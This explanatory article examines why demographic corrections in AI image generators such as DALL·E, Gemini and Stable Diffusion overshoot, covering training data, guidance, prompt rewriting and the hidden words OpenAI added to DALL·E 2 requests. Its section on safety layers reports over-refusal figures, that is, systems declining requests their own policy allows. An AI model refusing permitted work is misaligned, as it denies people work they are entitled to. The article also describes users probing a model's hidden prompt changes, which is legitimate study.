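# Demographic representation in AI image generators: why corrections overshoot

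## How a text request becomes a picture of a person

An AI image generator is a program that produces pictures from written requests. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E models and their successors in ChatGPT, the image models in Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) reports that by December 2023 people were making over 34 million images a day with such tools.

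A sentence can mention a doctor without saying whether the doctor is a man or a woman, Black or white, thirty or sixty, but a realistic picture of the doctor can't leave these details open. When requests omit them, image generators have often shown a narrow range of people. Since 2022 their makers have tried to widen that range, and some of the corrections have changed people whom the request had already described.

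The request "a doctor" is underspecified because it leaves the person's sex, ethnicity and age open. Doctors of every description exist, so no single picture can get those attributes wrong, but the mix across many pictures can. The mix that a system produces for an underspecified request is its demographic default, and a default of only white men is too narrow. "A pope", by contrast, is a fixed-attribute request, meaning that its wording or historical setting settles some of those attributes. Only a baptized man can become pope, as Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues point out in *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduces a test set for this problem called DivBench. A good system should therefore include women when asked for doctors but not when asked for popes.

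Google's Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that.

A request can fix an attribute without naming it. In DivBench, the attribute may come from the word itself ("actress"), an institution's rules ("pope") or the historical record ("president of the United States", an office that no woman has held). Most such requests fix only some of a person's attributes. "A female data engineer", an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), settles sex but leaves age, ethnicity and appearance open, so a good system should still vary those. A location can affect the ethnic mix of a crowd without fixing the ethnicity of any one person in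 it. Baum and Villasenor compare street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, where realistic crowds would have different mixes.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that the model should follow any attributes the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. "A female pope" is a fixed-attribute request too, with the sex fixed as female.

### The request on its way to the image model

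In a commercial system, other software usually processes the user's words before the image model does. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which OpenAI published to describe the model's risks, tests and safeguards, gives one example. The user types a request to ChatGPT, which may refuse it. Classifiers, models that sort text or images into categories, scan the conversation for breaches of OpenAI's usage policy, and blocklists catch particular terms. If the request passes these checks, GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, writes the text that DALL·E 3 receives, filling in details where the user was vague.

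This automatic editing is called prompt rewriting. It is usually used to add detail, because longer descriptions tend to give better pictures. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 to "generate a banana", the rewritten prompt specified a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Use prompt rewriter*, shows a one-line request for a raccoon in formal clothes expanded into a long paragraph that includes a crisp white shirt and swirling brushstrokes. Prompt rewriting can just as easily add a sex or an ethnicity to a request for a picture of a doctor.

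Whether anyone outside the company sees the rewritten request depends on the product. Microsoft, which offers DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, always rewrites the request and returns the new version to the developer. Google Cloud turns its rewriter on by default for some versions of its Imagen model and lets developers turn it off, but it returns the rewritten request only if the original had fewer than 30 words. People who use a finished app may not see the rewritten request at all. In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (2023), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio coined the term "shadow prompting" for such hidden changes and objected that they keep users and researchers from discovering a model's real biases.

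The language model that rewrites the user's request receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider writes and the user normally does not see. Adding one sentence to these instructions can affect every picture of a person that the service produces.

The rewritten text next goes to a text encoder, a model that turns words into an embedding, which is a set of numbers that the image generator can use. Park and colleagues write this part of the path as two formulas:

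e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the request, s is a system prompt, f is the text-processing module and e is the embedding. The image generator g combines e with random noise, ε, to produce the finished image x. Older systems used encoders such as CLIP and T5, which take no instructions, so they had no s. Many newer systems use a language model as the encoder, and its system prompt is a second hidden text, separate from any instructions to a rewriter.

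*i1* (2026), a paper on an open recipe for training image models, reproduces the instruction that Alibaba's Qwen-Image wraps around each request. The instruction is to describe the image in terms of colour, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and the spatial relationships of objects and background. The encoder processes the user's words in the context of this instruction, and the software then keeps only the numbers that belong to the user's words. The instruction doesn't mention people, but it helps determine e, so it can affect who appears in the picture.

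A demographic assumption can enter at any of these stages, and a test from the spring of 2024 separates two of them, prompt rewriting and image generation. Baum and Villasenor had DALL·E 3 make 20 images of "a successful person" and read the rewritten prompts. A typical prompt placed the person in a tailored suit in an office with a view of the skyline, and none mentioned ethnicity, sex or age. All 20 pictures still showed someone who appeared white, male and young, so those traits came from the image generator rather than the rewriter. The sample is small, but such a uniform result leaves little doubt about the direction of the default.

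### From embedding to picture

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. Developers build such a model by adding random noise to pictures and training a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, while the embedding steers the process toward an image that fits the request.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current system with this structure. Its encoder is a language model that can also process images. A second network does the denoising on a compressed grid instead of on pixels. A third component translates between grid and pixels at a ratio of 16 to 1 along each side, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide corresponds to a grid 64 cells wide. The starting noise changes from run to run, so the same words can produce a different doctor each time. How much the doctors differ depends on what the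 network learned in training.

ChatGPT moved to a different design in March 2025. OpenAI calls GPT-4o an "autoregressive omni model". The model handles both text and images, and it produces output piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that because the same model conducts the conversation and makes the picture, it can use the earlier chat and its general knowledge directly. The two designs can be combined. A sample picture in that launch post shows a whiteboard sketch in which a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, feeds a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. OpenAI did not present the sketch as a specification.

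Google has moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) both place their models in a family of "natively multimodal" reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduces a "thinking mode" that goes further by searching the web and reasoning before producing the picture. These changes should help with fixed-attribute requests, since a model that has learned who the popes were can use that knowledge when it produces an image of one. They probably also make the process harder to inspect, because more of the interpretation happens inside the model and less in a rewritten prompt that an outsider might read.

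OpenAI listed three layers of safety checks for 4o image generation: the chat model can refuse, classifiers can block the request before it reaches the image tool, and further classifiers and a monitoring model can block the picture before the user sees it. Each layer can also cause over-refusal, which means declining a request that the provider's own policy allows. In OpenAI's tests on thousands of adversarial conversations written by outside testers, adding the chat model's refusals to the other two layers raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the latter score fell only from 0.996 to 0.993.

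These checks screen for forbidden content. The test categories in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* include sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and self-harm. None covers a mismatch between the people requested and the people shown, so an image of a female pope could pass every check even if the user didn't ask for the pope to be a woman.

### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can change the people in its pictures at five points: the training data, model training, the request, the finished image, and the availability of the feature.

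Developers start with the training data. They filter out some images and can add others, and either choice changes what the model learns about who doctors are. During training, they can also push the model toward preferred results. Google DeepMind lists two methods: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which rewards outputs that people or rating models prefer. In 2025, OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to this later phase of training.

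The remaining options are post-hoc controls, which a provider adds around a trained model without altering it. The provider can insert words into a user's request, as OpenAI apparently did with DALL·E 2 in 2022, instruct a language model to rewrite the request, or refuse it. It can also block an image after the model generates it. If nothing else works quickly enough, it can withdraw the feature, as Google did with Gemini's images of people on 22 February 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

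Post-hoc controls are attractive because they are fast and cheap. OpenAI tested more elaborate setups for DALL·E 3, including a second rewriting step that scored better on the company's internal measure of desired behaviour. But it launched the model with only a tuned system prompt, saying it wanted to balance performance against complexity and delay.

The remedy for an image failure should ideally depend on its cause, and the Qwen Team has automated that decision. Its system collects more training data if the model lacks knowledge, uses reinforcement learning if the model's behaviour is poorly aligned, and uses an improved rewriter if the model has the ability but misunderstood the request. The team does not discuss demographic failures, and a narrow default could plausibly fall into any of the three categories.

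### Two errors, and erasure

Under-diversification means drawing too narrow a range of people for an underspecified request, as with the twenty successful white men. Over-diversification means changing attributes that a fixed-attribute request has settled, as when Gemini produced racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War in early 2024. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of 756 fact-checked cases to measure this "tax", meaning how far instructions to diversify make pictures of historical figures demographically false.

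Friedrich and colleagues give each error its own score:

precision = correct labels ÷ labels that appear in the pictures

recall = correct labels ÷ labels that ought to be possible

If sex is the only attribute measured, both "male" and "female" are correct for "a farmer". A system that produces only men scores 1/1 on precision and 1/2 on recall, and the low recall indicates under-diversification. For "a pope", only "male" is correct. A system that produces popes of both sexes scores 1/2 on precision and 1/1 on recall, and the low precision indicates over-diversification. A single "diversity" score would not distinguish these two errors.

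DivBench's scores are only as reliable as its labels. Of its 60 entries, 20 leave sex and race open, 20 fix sex and 20 fix race. It sorts people into two sexes and four broad ethnic groups, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. Some entries are also hard to defend. For example, DivBench lists "Olympic medal winner" as a request that fixes a person's race.

Many of the failures in the following years come from a context-blind rule, a control that a provider applies the same way whether or not the request already determines the person's attributes. For example, an instruction to vary the sex of every person shown will improve pictures of farmers but introduce errors into pictures of popes, who have all been men.

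Erasure is a group's disappearance from the output. A narrow default can cause it, as when no woman appeared among the twenty successful people. Data filters can contribute, because women appeared disproportionately in the sexual imagery that OpenAI's filters removed. OpenAI loosened the broad filters for DALL·E 3 partly for that reason. Refusals can also erase a group, and they leave the user no skewed picture to complain about. About a year before the release of DALL·E 3, Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would produce images of "men kissing men" but not of "women kissing women", and inferred that OpenAI's measures against pornography were the cause.

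### Main events, 2022–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Thao Phan and Fabian Offert find evidence that DALL·E 2 adds demographic words to requests, according to Salvaggio |
| 3 October 2023 | OpenAI publishes the DALL·E 3 system card, which describes rewriting by ChatGPT |
| Early February 2024 | Google launches images of people in the Gemini app |
| 22 February 2024 | Google announces a pause in Gemini's images of people |
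| 23 February 2024 | Raghavan publishes Google's explanation |
| July 2024 | Wan and colleagues publish a test of historical accuracy under diversity instructions |
| 25 March 2025 | OpenAI makes native 4o image generation the default in ChatGPT |
| July 2025 | Friedrich and colleagues publish DivBench |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 3 Pro Image |
| December 2025 | Park and colleagues publish a study of system prompts and demographic bias |
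| February 2026 | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
| 21 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes the ChatGPT Images 2.0 system card |
| May 2026 | The Qwen Team publishes its report on Qwen-Image-2.0 |
| 2026, after 21 April | OpenAI publishes the ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card |

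## What training data and data filters do to the default person

Before a provider adds any correction, an image model's demographic default comes mostly from its training data, usually a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the people in one such collection, a public set of about 400 million images. The software found almost 200 million people large enough in the picture to classify. It labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or appeared in mixed groups. It labeled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half got no racial label because the picture showed too little to judge. The racial labels it did assign are rough, since two human annotators agreed with each other on race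 hardly more than they agreed with the software.

A ratio of 42 to 35 is too mild to explain why a model draws nearly all men for one job and nearly all women for another. That difference depends on the words that accompany each picture. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions used each word. They then generated up to 100 usable images per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation across words in the share of women generated.

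That is good evidence that the data matters, although it is a correlation, and the dataset was a stand-in for the later, larger one the two models were trained on. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white. The racial associations in the data are still clear enough. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their overall share would predict.

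### Captions that mention the exception

Captions skew the training data further, because people tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that 68% of the training captions for female mechanics stated their sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Many pictures of women therefore teach the model what "female mechanic" means, so the captions that say only "mechanic" go with men even more often than mechanic captions do overall.

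Their figures for engineers show how large the effect can be. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but the share was 40% where the caption mentioned the person's sex and only 10% where it didn't. Stable Diffusion also drew women in 10% of its pictures of engineers when the prompt, like those last captions, didn't mention sex.

### Sampling that favours the typical picture

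The default can narrow again when the model generates an image. Most diffusion systems use a technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two predictions at each denoising step, one with the user's request and one without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

ŝ = s₀ + ω(s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the prediction without the request, s₁ is the prediction with it, and ω is the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 the system uses s₁. Developers set ω higher because the pictures then match the request better, but this also makes the pictures more alike.

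Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain why strong guidance makes images less varied. At first the image is almost pure noise, and the request pulls it toward an average of all the pictures that fit, weighted toward the most common kinds. Strong guidance increases this pull. By the time the noise has cleared enough for distinct kinds to separate, most runs are already close to the most common one. Rarer kinds are still possible, but few runs produce them. The proof uses a simplified mathematical model of the data, and experiments on large image models confirmed that strong early guidance reduces variety.

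Jin and colleagues did not look at sex or race, but Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) looked at sex in *How I Met Your Bias*. They trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The model exaggerated this pattern at high guidance and weakened it at low guidance. With Stable Diffusion, they varied the number of denoising steps instead. The share of men in images of "a portrait photo of a lawyer" ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the number of steps had a measurable effect, but women never made up much more than 5%.

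The default person differs between systems and can change with small differences in wording. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) found that for the prompt "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men from "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women from "a photo of an attorney at work". A provider that wants to correct a default therefore has to know which way it leans for that prompt.

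### What the early audits found

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of" a worker in each of ten occupations. They generated 100 images per occupation and compared the results with US labour statistics. The audit classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. It classified every generated housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female.

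Bianchi and colleagues classified each picture by comparing its CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own sex and race. They used only two sexes and three races, so they counted every face as white, Black or Asian, even if it matched none of them well.

In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to identify as white, but the model drew most chefs as white and most cooks as not white, so it wasn't simply exaggerating real proportions in this case. Bianchi and colleagues connect the reversal to prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. Even when the prompt specified "a white poor person", most pictures showed people with darker skin.

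In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues extended the comparison to 146 professions and three systems. To avoid assigning a sex or race to people who do not exist, they generated 2,040 reference images from requests that named combinations of gender and ethnicity, and sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then matched each picture of a worker to a cluster. The cluster made up mostly of reference images of white men accounted for 40% of the workers.

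The table groups the professions into fifths by the percentage of women in each profession's US workforce. The columns for the three systems give the percentage of pictures that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Professions | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
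| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real figures at both extremes but fell short in the mixed professions, while DALL·E 2 fell short everywhere. The clusters don't count people directly, but a second method ranked the systems in the same order. When Luccioni and colleagues ran the pictures through captioning software, women accounted for 38% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, against 47% of the workforce. They could not say why DALL·E 2 did worst, because it was a closed system and they could not check whether OpenAI was filtering or altering their requests.

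### The dispute over amplification

Both audits compared generated pictures with the American workforce. As Roos and colleagues point out about Bianchi's study, such a comparison can't show whether a model amplified the bias in its training data or merely copied it. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with its training data instead, for 62 occupations. For each one they measured amplification as

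A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, G is 10 and T is 25, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. If T includes only the pictures whose captions don't mention sex, it falls to 10, and the amplification disappears.

Across all the occupations, the simple comparison gave an average amplification of 12.57 points. Leaving out captions that mentioned sex reduced it to 8.66. Choosing captions whose wording resembled the test requests gave 6.76, and doing both gave 4.35. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as requests, the average fell to 0.68.

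Part of the difference arose because "president" meant different things in the captions and the generated images. Captions containing the word often referred to the head of a company or an association, but the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produced heads of state, often American ones. Treating the two as the same job makes it look as if the model added a bias that it did not.

These results are good evidence that the early measurements overstated how much the model itself adds, but some amplification remains. Two of the four test requests still showed a statistically significant amount after both adjustments, and training captions that didn't mention sex still produced 2.05 points of amplification when used as requests.

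The dispute matters to a developer deciding what to fix, though someone who types "an engineer" will see a man in nine pictures out of ten either way. If the skew comes mostly from the training captions, better captions should help, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble the requests people make. If sampling adds much of the skew, new captions won't remove that part.

### How a safety filter removed women

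Developers also change the data on purpose. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) documents an early case of a safety measure with a demographic side effect. Before training, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It trained them on a few hundred examples of each category, then repeatedly asked people to label images that were hard to classify. OpenAI reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget, so it set the classifiers to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if they also caught many harmless images. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

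To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

Filtering out sexual and violent images unintentionally changed the ratio of women to men in DALL·E 2's training data. The filters used only the images, so the captions provided a separate check. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared in them 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suspected that the original data might show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. A press report in the AI Incident Database called the resulting loss of women from the model's pictures "erasure".

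The change in the captions looks too small to explain the change in the images of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. Losses may have been much larger than average in some kinds of picture, and guidance may have increased the imbalance further.

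### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI kept the filters and gave more weight to the kinds of pictures the filters had removed too often. In an invented example, a collection contains 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 200 pictures of women and 50 of men. Pictures of women then make up 300 of the remaining 750, or 40%.

1. The developer draws equally large random samples from the original collection and the filtered one.
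2. A simple classifier learns to estimate the probability that a picture came from the original sample. Suppose it can distinguish only women from men. Women are 50% of the original sample and 40% of the filtered one, so the probability for a picture of a woman is 50/(50 + 40), or 5/9. For a man it is 50/(50 + 60), or 5/11.
3. The developer divides that probability by the probability that the picture came from the filtered sample. The resulting weight is (5/9)/(4/9) = 1.25 for a woman and (5/11)/(6/11) ≈ 0.83 for a man.
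4. During training, the developer multiplies each picture's loss, the error that the model learns to reduce, by its weight. The 300 women now count as 300 × 1.25 = 375 pictures, and the 450 men also count as 375.

OpenAI's classifier picked up many features at once, so nobody had to list the groups that needed correcting. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier crude, because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give the same weight to every picture that passed the filter, and the correction would have no effect.

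After reweighting, the drop for "woman" shrank from 14% to about 1%, and "man" became about 1% more frequent than before filtering. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words here; The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the right order.) OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model on the reweighted data, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had gone wrong.

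Reweighting was meant only to undo the filter's effect on the balance of the data, so it leaves in place the unfiltered model's tendency to draw more men than women as chief executives. It also can't restore the pictures the filter deleted. If every picture of women in some setting is gone, extra weight on other pictures of women won't teach the model what that setting looks like.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

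OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3, partly because of this side effect, and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful images. The change left more training data, but OpenAI published no figures on its separate effect on how often the model drew women.

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from innocent requests such as "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". A model trained on more suggestive material plausibly needs more supervision later, though OpenAI did not blame the looser filters. The company added a classifier that checks each finished image. If it detects a racy picture, the system runs the request again and steers the denoising away from that kind of result. On a set of requests designed to provoke the problem, the rate of racy pictures fell to 0.7%.

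The people in the early testers' pictures were mostly white, young and female. To address this default, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT rewrote requests and left the training data as it was.

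## Adding hidden demographic words to requests: DALL-E 2 in 2022

A year before DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to correct a default in DALL·E 2 without retraining the model. It gave DALL·E 2 to a limited group of testers in April 2022, and some of them reported biased pictures. A request for a CEO returned almost only white men, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make the people in the pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population".

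The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a request described a person, such as a "firefighter," without specifying race or gender. The phrase suggested a change to the software around the model, but the company didn't describe the change in the post. Two days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) repeated the description with "CEO" as the example and announced that the company would invite a million people from its waiting list and start selling credits.

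Neither post explained how the system would recognize an underspecified request. A rule based only on the presence of demographic words would treat "a firefighter" and "a pope" alike. The target also didn't vary by job. A system that reflects the world's population should draw women as about half of all firefighters and half of all nurses.

### The claim of a twelvefold improvement

OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after the company applied the technique. It did not publish the number of users, the requests, the exact question or the two rates behind the ratio.

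Without those rates, the size of the improvement is unclear. If the figure compares percentages, the share of users who saw diverse people could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. The starting share can't have been much above 8%, because 12 times a larger share would exceed 100%. On that reading, the figure suggests that users rarely saw the old pictures as diverse, but it doesn't show that they usually saw the new ones that way.

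The evaluation also measured users' impressions rather than whether the pictures matched the world's population, which was the stated aim. DALL·E 2 returned four pictures for each request, and a user could reasonably call a set diverse if it showed three white men and one Black woman. A system that drew women half the time would still return four men for one request in 16. To test for a match with the world's population, OpenAI would have had to count the people shown across many requests, and it reported no such count.

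The figure also could not detect over-diversification. If the system had started drawing women as popes, users could truthfully have said that the pictures included more diverse people, and the figure would have risen.

### How users found the added words

On the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that DALL·E 2 produced images of people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding demographic words to some requests.

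New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results from three requests.

| Request | Person in the picture | Words in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "a person holding a sign that says" | A Black woman | BLACK |
| "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says" | A woman | FEMALE |
| Pixel art of a stick figure "in front of a text sign that says" | A man | BLACK MALE |

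These tests relied on the fact that image generators often copy words from the request into the picture. *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, gives the example of a picture of a Halifax pier covered in rough versions of the word "Halifax". If OpenAI's system adds "black" to the end of Zhang's first request, the model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and draws that sign. If the system adds the same word to "a firefighter", only the firefighter changes, and the user can't tell that a word was added.

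The words on the signs are unlikely to have appeared by chance. DALL·E 2 often garbled its lettering, and Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely include coherent text unless it is in the prompt. The words also matched the people beside them, as one would expect if the same hidden word had influenced both.

Garbled lettering would have been much weaker evidence. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) argued that some of the model's apparent nonsense had meaning, since "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to produce birds. But when AI Weirdness used garbled labels from the model's own chart of mammals as prompts, the results included food, grand buildings and snails.

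The model might also have learned to draw signs with words like "Black" on them from photographs of demonstrators holding such signs. That could explain Zhang's first picture, but it hardly explains a pixel-art figure captioned BLACK MALE.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the main point, telling New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person without specifying race or gender, the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add a particular race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". That presumably meant a weighted random draw, in which a group making up a fifth of the world's population would appear in about a fifth of the altered requests.

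The signs suggest that OpenAI added at least some of the words to the end of the request, since they completed the sentence. The full list of words, the share of requests that OpenAI altered, and the test it used to find those requests remain unconfirmed.

### Offert and Phan's criticism

Fabian Offert and Thao Phan, who study digital culture, accept that a user comparing results from before and after 18 July would have seen a more even mix of sexes and races, but they object to how OpenAI achieved it. A reader of the announcement would have assumed that the company had improved the model's sampling or changed what the model had learned. Instead, in their words, it "did not fix the model but the user". They see this as a sign that developers now treat large image models as complete and find it easier to improve people's requests.

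They also think "bias" is the wrong word for the problem, because it suggests a statistical error. In their view, DALL·E 2 accurately reproduced the whiteness that has long dominated Western visual culture, a pattern so persistent that OpenAI could interrupt it only with a blunt tool like hidden words. They concede that the hidden words challenged the assumption that a person is white unless the request says otherwise, but they consider the measure mainly self-serving, because it let OpenAI go ahead with a commercial product without confronting the cause.

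The criticism of the announcement seems fair, since users could learn almost nothing from the phrase "system level". The claim that OpenAI regarded the model as beyond improvement is harder to accept, because the company had also reweighted DALL·E 2's training data to correct an imbalance caused by its filters. Those filters also weaken the argument about visual culture, because OpenAI's own engineering may have caused part of the skew in DALL·E 2's pictures.

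### What happened to the pictures

Isolating the effect of the hidden words would require running the same model with and without them. Only OpenAI could do that, and it declined to give New Scientist access to DALL·E 2 for independent tests. Outside researchers could only compare DALL·E 2 with other systems, which also differed in their training data and design.

Some of these comparisons suggest that the measure worked. When Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for people in various occupations, they got a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi made 408 pictures with each of three systems in October 2022, using requests such as "portrait of a friendly person". DALL·E 2's pictures had a more even range of skin colours than those from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion.

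DALL-E 2 still drew mostly men, although weights based on the world's population should have produced about as many women. Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they had only 12 pictures for each adjective.

A *JAMA Surgery* study of how the systems depict surgeons shows the sharpest contrast between them. Its lead author was Rohaid Ali, a neurosurgical resident at Brown University, according to Texas Public Radio's *AI tool amplifies, perpetuates racial and gender bias new study shows* (2023). In May 2023, Ali and colleagues asked the same three systems for "a photo of the face of" a surgeon in each of eight specialties. Seven reviewers then categorized the 2,400 pictures by sex and race.

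| Group | Women (%) | Not white (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practising US surgeons | 14.7 | 22.8 |
| US surgeons in training | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Scimex's *AI image generators think 98% of surgeons are white and male* says that DALL·E 2, the best of the three generators, did "a reasonable job" of reflecting real surgeons. That is true of practicing surgeons, but DALL·E 2 fell well short of the figures for trainees and far short of OpenAI's target, which was to reflect the world's population.

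A short calculation shows how far. Let q be the share of surgeon requests to which the system added a sex, and d the share of women that the model drew without help. If half the added words were female and the model always followed them, then

share of women = 0.5q + (1 − q)d

Even if the unaided model drew no women (d = 0), a result of 15.9% means that q was only about 32%, and a higher d would make q lower. So either the system left most of these requests unchanged, the images often didn't reflect the added words, or OpenAI had changed the measure by May 2023. The close match with the share of women among practising surgeons may be a coincidence.

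Other results for DALL·E 2 are mixed. *Assessment of the bias of artificial intelligence generated images* (Cevik, 2023), a smaller comparison of surgeon images, classified half of DALL·E 2's surgeons as dark-skinned and all of Midjourney's as light-skinned. But Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in DALL·E 2's pictures of workers than in Stable Diffusion's. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found almost no women among DALL·E 2's CEOs and computer programmers, and no Black people in 72% of the occupations tested.

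For that last study, Naik and Nushi used DALL·E 2's API, which lets other companies' software request pictures. OpenAI didn't say in its announcements whether the measure applied to the API. If the measure ran only in OpenAI's own app, that would explain their result, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it did.

### Reported failures

The leaked words are the best-documented failure, because anyone can read them in the pictures. The Daily Beast printed several examples in September 2022. The testers had set out to expose the words, but they could also have appeared for someone who just wanted a picture of a person with a blank sign.

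There is much less evidence that the system overrode explicit descriptions. In July 2022, a participant in *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, linked to the results of "Mario as a real Italian man" as an apparent case of the system changing a stated ethnicity. The participant had also noticed what looked like random variation in the ethnicity of some storyboard characters, but found that DALL·E followed requests that specified a Black woman or man. These are anecdotes from one forum post, and nobody in the thread tested them systematically.

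Image models of that period often failed to follow a stated attribute even when nobody had altered the request, so a picture that contradicts its request doesn't prove that hidden words were responsible. Naik and Nushi found that at least 9% of DALL·E 2's pictures of a "black mail carrier" showed white people. Stable Diffusion, which they ran from its public code, made such errors more often: 24% of its pictures of "a female police officer" showed men, and 53% of its pictures of "a male receptionist" showed women.

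Demographic words can have side effects even when the model follows them. For the request "a portrait of an announcer", DALL·E 2 drew mostly men. When Naik and Nushi added "female", it drew women, but most of them appeared East Asian.

The pictures also became less realistic by one common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The score, where lower is better, rose from 201 to 237, while "male announcer" scored 164. The researchers typed these words openly, but a hidden word would presumably have the same effect.

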